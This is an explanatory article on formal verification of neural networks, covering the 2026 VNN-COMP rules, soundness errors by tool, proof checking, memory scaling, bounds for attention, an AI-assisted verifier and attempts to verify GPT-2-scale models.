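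Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark uses logic problems with known answers. It has 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables each. A network with one hidden layer encodes each formula, through the kind of construction that Katz and colleagues used to prove NP-completeness. Its inputs range from 0 to 1, and it has two outputs. The first reaches 1 when an assignment of zeros and ones satisfies every clause, and the second is positive if any input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The verifier must decide whether some input makes the first output at least 1 while the second is at most 0. Such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the benchmark can expose both false proofs and false alarms. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and two other verifiers answered all 100 correctly.

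Most competition problems still have no known answer. In 2026, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties in the vision transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so the competition gave ACT full credit. ACT may be better at these problems, or it may have a bug like Marabou's.

### What counts as a counterexample?

When two tools disagree, the competition's organisers require the tool that reports a violation to supply an input that causes it. Earlier competitions accepted inputs that broke the constraints by a small amount, to allow for rounding, but this tolerance changed the problem by enlarging the ball of allowed inputs.

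Suppose two verifiers check the worked network for ε = 1.59995. One correctly proves that every margin is positive. The other returns x = 1.60004, where the margin is −0.00002. That input lies 0.00009 outside the ball, so with a tolerance of 0.0001, both answers would count as correct.

Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The input must now satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard software library. If the output also violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that reported a proof is wrong. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still receives full points, but its answer can't be used against another tool. Two tools that contradict each other can therefore still both earn points, but only when the output is within that margin.

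The reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so in the example at x = 1.5999999 it could return a margin of zero and count a correct proof as an error. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that such cases depend on numerical details, and say that keeping the software fixed at least makes the outcome reproducible.

The table shows the incorrect results in the main track, which had 3,373 problems. Five of the 13 tools had none.

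| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 on three others |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Boolean formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on aircraft collision avoidance |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generators |
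| CORA | 1 | Boolean formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

This category combines false proofs with counterexamples that were missing or failed the check, and Ladner and colleagues don't give separate totals. The difference matters to users because a false proof makes an unsafe network look safe, while a rejected counterexample may only be formatted wrongly, with the property really violated. Agate's developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a late bug in the code that wrote them out, so its 955 errors are probably weak evidence about its proofs. NeuralSAT's 94 errors could be of either kind.

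The error counts can also miss false proofs, because the organisers penalise a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool can therefore have a low count even if its method is unsound. SobolBox, for example, samples the network at many points, searches for the extremes of its output, and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer says this is unsound, yet the competition credited it with 204 proofs and recorded only two errors. α,β-CROWN's single error is better evidence of reliability, since its method is sound in theory and it gave 3,164 correct answers, but it still shows that the leading tool can return a wrong result.

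### Proofs that a small program can check

A counterexample is easy to confirm because it is a single input. A reported proof usually comes with no evidence beyond the verifier's output, and the verifier is a large program that may call a commercial solver. Proof-producing verifiers write out a record of each proof, which a separate, much simpler program can check.

For the worked network at ε = 1.5, the record could consist of the split at x = 0 and the two resulting bounds, 0.05 on the right and 0.3 on the left. The checker confirms that the two cases cover the whole ball, that each relaxing line is valid, and that both bounds are positive. CROWN-style bounds are valid for any permitted slopes and multipliers, so the checker doesn't need to search for good ones. It could read them from the record and evaluate the formula once, using exact fractions. An error in the optimiser might make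 the record useless, but it couldn't make the checker accept a false claim.

These records can become very long for larger networks because β-CROWN may split one property into hundreds of thousands of cases. A full record would also have to justify the bounds on every hidden neuron and any cutting planes, since an invalid cut could exclude a real adversarial example.

Proof production remains a research topic. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 system but note that it works with only one verifier. Ladner and colleagues cite further work from 2025 and 2026, and say that requiring proofs is a longer-term goal for the competition. For now, most certified accuracies depend on the verifier's code being correct. Even an exact checker would confirm only the theorem about real numbers, so it would accept the proof for the worked network and miss the tie at x = 1.5999999.

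## How large a network can be certified today?

A network's number of parameters (its trained weights and biases) is a poor predictor of whether a verifier can certify it. In the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 properties of two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters each. Success depends more on the number of unstable neurons, the depth, the number of inputs, the radius ε and the kinds of operation in the network.

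### What makes a network hard to certify

Even a huge network is easy to verify if all its neurons are stable in the ε-ball. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of problems, ReLUSplitter, that makes networks harder to verify by adding unstable neurons without changing any output. A small example shows how this can work. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation y always lies between 1 and 3, so that the neuron outputs y. Two unstable neurons can produce the same value:

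y = 2 + ReLU(y − 2) − ReLU(2 − y)

Relaxing both with lines of slope ½ gives a lower bound of y − 0.5 instead of y. The set mixes original and rewritten networks. SuperSimple, a baseline tool that runs CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved 28 of the set's properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 96.

These errors grow with depth. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) measured the effect in recurrent networks, which read a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and apply the same layer at each step. It perturbed a single token and looked for the largest radius that IBP could certify. In GRUs, a common type of recurrent network, the median radius for a token 16 steps back from the output was between 3 and 7 millionths of the median for the token adjacent to the output. At 128 steps, IBP certified no radius. CROWN's bounds are tighter, but they also loosen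 with depth.

The number of inputs determines which kind of splitting is practical. Halving the range of each of five inputs creates 32 boxes, but doing the same for the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image would create 2³⁰⁷². α,β-CROWN could solve 20 of 21 competition problems on image generators with up to 68 million parameters because those networks have only five inputs.

A small enough ε can remove almost any of these difficulties. The competition's MetaRoom networks, which recognise objects from a robot's camera, have up to 7.4 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN settled 99 of their 100 problems. The camera movements in those problems are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

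### When the bounds don't fit in memory

A backward pass has to store coefficient matrices as well as the network's weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, estimate the peak for a network with d layers of width h as

(d + C)·h² numbers

where C is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at once. One hidden layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs takes about 4 GB for its weights alone. Running CROWN on a network with that layer, for 2,048 inputs at a time, used 26.8 GB.

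Tensor parallelism, one of two tested ways of sharing this load between GPUs, divides both the weights and the coefficients. With two GPUs, it halved peak memory to 13.5 GB on each. However, computing tight bounds for hidden neurons inside the divided layers would require the GPUs to communicate at every step, so the implementation uses IBP for those neurons. The output bounds matched the single-GPU bounds on a small two-layer network, but differed by as much as 5.6 on four-layer networks and by 792 on a six-layer one. The looser bounds are still sound, but a difference of 792 would make most proofs impossible.

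Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the stored weights. The GPUs assemble each full weight matrix just before using it, then discard it. This gives exactly the same bounds as one GPU, down to the last bit, and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks. The estimated peak with P GPUs is

(d/P + 1 + C)·h² numbers

so adding more GPUs can't reduce it below (1 + C)·h², because every GPU still holds full coefficient matrices.

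Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method to complete a proof on the larger of the competition's two CIFAR-100 networks. That network already fits on one GPU, so the result shows that the method works with branch and bound, but not that it can handle larger networks. They also found that once splitting begins, the slopes take up more memory than the weights. If each of 10,000 neurons has its own slopes for a previous layer of 10,000, the 100 million slopes take up 0.4 GB in single precision, and dividing the weights does not reduce this.

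### Beyond layers of ReLUs

CROWN was originally described for networks in which each layer feeds only the next. Kaidi Xu and colleagues removed that restriction in 2020 with auto_LiRPA, short for "automatic linear relaxation based perturbation analysis". The library represents a function as a computation graph, in which each node is a simple operation and the edges carry results from one operation to the next. Li and colleagues give the example of ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, which consists of a multiplication, a subtraction, a ReLU and an addition.

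For each type of operation, auto_LiRPA needs linear lower and upper bounds that hold over a box of possible inputs. Additions and multiplications by fixed weights are already linear, so they add no error. The backward pass then visits the nodes in reverse order. If several later operations use the same value, the pass adds their coefficients.

This matters for residual networks (ResNets), where a block outputs h + F(h), its input plus a correction. If the bound on F(h) has a coefficient of −0.4 on h, it partly cancels the input's coefficient of 1, leaving 0.6. The graph can also include functions outside the network. For a neural controller, the graph can combine the controller with the equations of the machine it controls and a function that measures stability.

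Splitting had a similar restriction, because a split at zero removes all the error from a ReLU, but no single split does this for a curved function. In 2024, Zhouxing Shi and colleagues introduced GenBaB, which splits a neuron's range at a chosen point and relaxes each part separately. It looks up good split points in a precomputed table and uses existing linear bounds to estimate which split would help most.

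Splitting an input range can tighten the bounds, as with the function x² between −1 and 1. The best upper line over the whole range is the constant 1, which is too high by 1 at zero. After a split at zero, the upper lines are −x on the left and x on the right, and each is too high by at most 0.25. Further splits keep reducing the error but never eliminate it.

### Why is attention so hard to bound?

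Attention, the central operation in a transformer, combines information from different tokens or image patches. The network computes a query, a key and a value from each position, all of which are lists of numbers. It scores a pair of positions by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, and adding up the results. A function called softmax then converts the scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that sum to 1:

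weightⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

The output is the average of the values with these weights.

In an ordinary layer, a perturbation changes the neurons but not the weights that multiply them. In attention it changes both factors of each product. If x and y each lie between −1 and 1, their product has two natural lower bounds:

xy ≥ x + y − 1 and xy ≥ −x − y − 1

At x = y = 0, both bounds give −1, although the product is 0. Doubling the width of both ranges quadruples this error, while doubling the width of a ReLU's range only doubles its largest error. A larger ε therefore tends to loosen the bounds on products faster than those on ReLUs. A verifier can use any weighted average of the two bounds and optimise the weights, much as α-CROWN optimises slopes. It can also keep both bounds and use a ReLU to select the larger, as in the earlier network for max(p, q).

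Softmax causes a different error because its weights must sum to 1, but interval arithmetic bounds each one separately. Suppose two scores each lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and both positions have the value 10. The output is always 10. But each weight can range from 0.27 to 0.73, so interval arithmetic puts the output between 5.4 and 14.6.

*Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) computes each weight from differences between scores and tracks the variables the scores share, which preserves some of the relation between the weights. The averaging step then multiplies uncertain weights by uncertain values, which adds another set of product errors.

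The competition's vision transformers are simplified to make verification feasible. They have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. After training, batch normalisation is a fixed linear operation, while layer normalisation divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

### How the 2026 competition compared verifiers

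VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 sets of problems in its regular track. A set enters this track if at least half of the participants vote for it. Each team chose one of three cloud machines of equal cost, and the leading teams chose one with a 24 GB GPU. Time limits varied, but most sets had a total limit of up to six hours, which meant 100 seconds per problem for the CIFAR-100 networks.

A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for an incorrect result. Speed earned no bonus. The best tool on each set of problems received a score of 100 and the others a proportional share, so the 18 problems on VGG-16 counted as much as the 1,080 on small sentence classifiers.

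α,β-CROWN came first with 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400. It solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 problems. The table gives results for eight of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Problems | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Solved, α,β-CROWN | Solved, Vibecheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 100% | 100% |
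| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 100% | 100% |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 100% | 88.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet ResNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 88.5% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 80.0% | 48.9% |
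| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 61.5% | 55.5% |

α,β-CROWN solved every problem in 13 of the 24 sets. Its lowest rates outside the table were 63.3% on certifiably trained networks, chosen partly because they had timed out before, and 84.4% on a set of seven-layer classifiers with a short time limit. It also solved 91.7% of the problems on a small object detector.

Verifiers have improved a lot on the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues used to test Reluplex. In those tests, some properties took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

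### Why a solved problem is not a certified network

A problem counts as solved if a tool either proves the property or finds a counterexample, and on large networks counterexamples are often much easier to find than proofs. The tools found only counterexamples for the traffic-sign classifiers, whose weights are restricted to +1 and −1. In the competition's smaller extended track, they also found only counterexamples for the network with the most inputs, 1.2 million.

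The VGG-16 result is even harder to interpret because its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. Changing one pixel leaves most early neurons unaffected, so far fewer neurons are likely to be unstable than when every pixel can change. Ladner and colleagues don't list results by the number of pixels changed, and 18 images are too few to estimate certified accuracy.

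The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet sets exclude images that plain CROWN could certify. About 18% of the CIFAR-100 problems had known adversarial examples and were kept to help expose unsound tools. The vision transformer set, which uses an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, excludes both the images that CROWN can easily certify and those where a strong PGD attack succeeds. The rate of 61.5% therefore applies only to images of intermediate difficulty. These transformers classify only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

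The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 sets, alone or with collaborators, including the CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and transformer sets. Participants routinely propose problems, and removing those that CROWN solves easily makes the sets harder for methods like theirs. But the choice of problems still reflects what one group considers interesting and only just solvable.

### A verifier written by AI

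Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", meaning that a person describes what the program should do and the AI writes most of the code. The tool combines known techniques, including α-CROWN-style slopes and mixed-integer programming, with a GPU-based splitting method that they say may be new.

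Vibecheck finished ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had ranked those two second and third the year before. Vibecheck recorded no incorrect results and proved 35 fewer properties than α,β-CROWN, so two months of AI-assisted work nearly matched a verifier that researchers had developed over several years. But that work could build on the researchers' published methods, and the result is better evidence of how quickly AI can implement and combine such methods than of how large a network they can handle.

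### Attempts on GPT-type models

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applied a verification method to the full GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 transformer blocks. It perturbed the numbers that represent the input text inside the model and checked whether the predicted next token stayed the same. Bounding all 50,257 tokens individually would have taken too much computation, so the method checked the leading candidates and used a cruder bound for the rest.

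The paper tested 50 samples at each radius. At radii of 0.0005 and 0.001, PGD changed the prediction on two samples that the method had certified with one of its settings. The paper calls this a soundness violation, so certificates from that setting are not proofs.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) obtained exact results by asking for less. It verified a GPT-2-scale circuit, a network meant to explain a model's behaviour on a task, on a fixed list of prompts, one at a time. For robustness, it perturbed only the last internal vector, just before the circuit computes its scores. Without a final normalisation step, each score is a linear function of that vector, and the exact ℓ∞ radius is the smallest value, over all rival tokens, of

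margin / (sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' weights)

A margin of 2 and a sum of 40 would give a radius of 0.05. This proof does not cover perturbations of the text or of any earlier layer.

Other researchers are working with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding a list of directions, each scaled by any number between −1 and 1. Directions shared by several neurons record how those neurons vary together. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the zonotope verifier CORA to language models. In September 2026, Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen proposed ZonoGPT, a step "towards an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models", according to the paper's title.

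None of the competition's 24 regular sets contains a GPT-type model. The closest are sentence classifiers for two safety tasks, recognising when someone asks whether they are talking to a machine and recognising medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the result. The verifier checks only this small network. The input box is the smallest one that contains the numbers for a list of reworded versions of the sentence, so a rewording that is not on the list can fall outside the box, where the guarantee does not apply.
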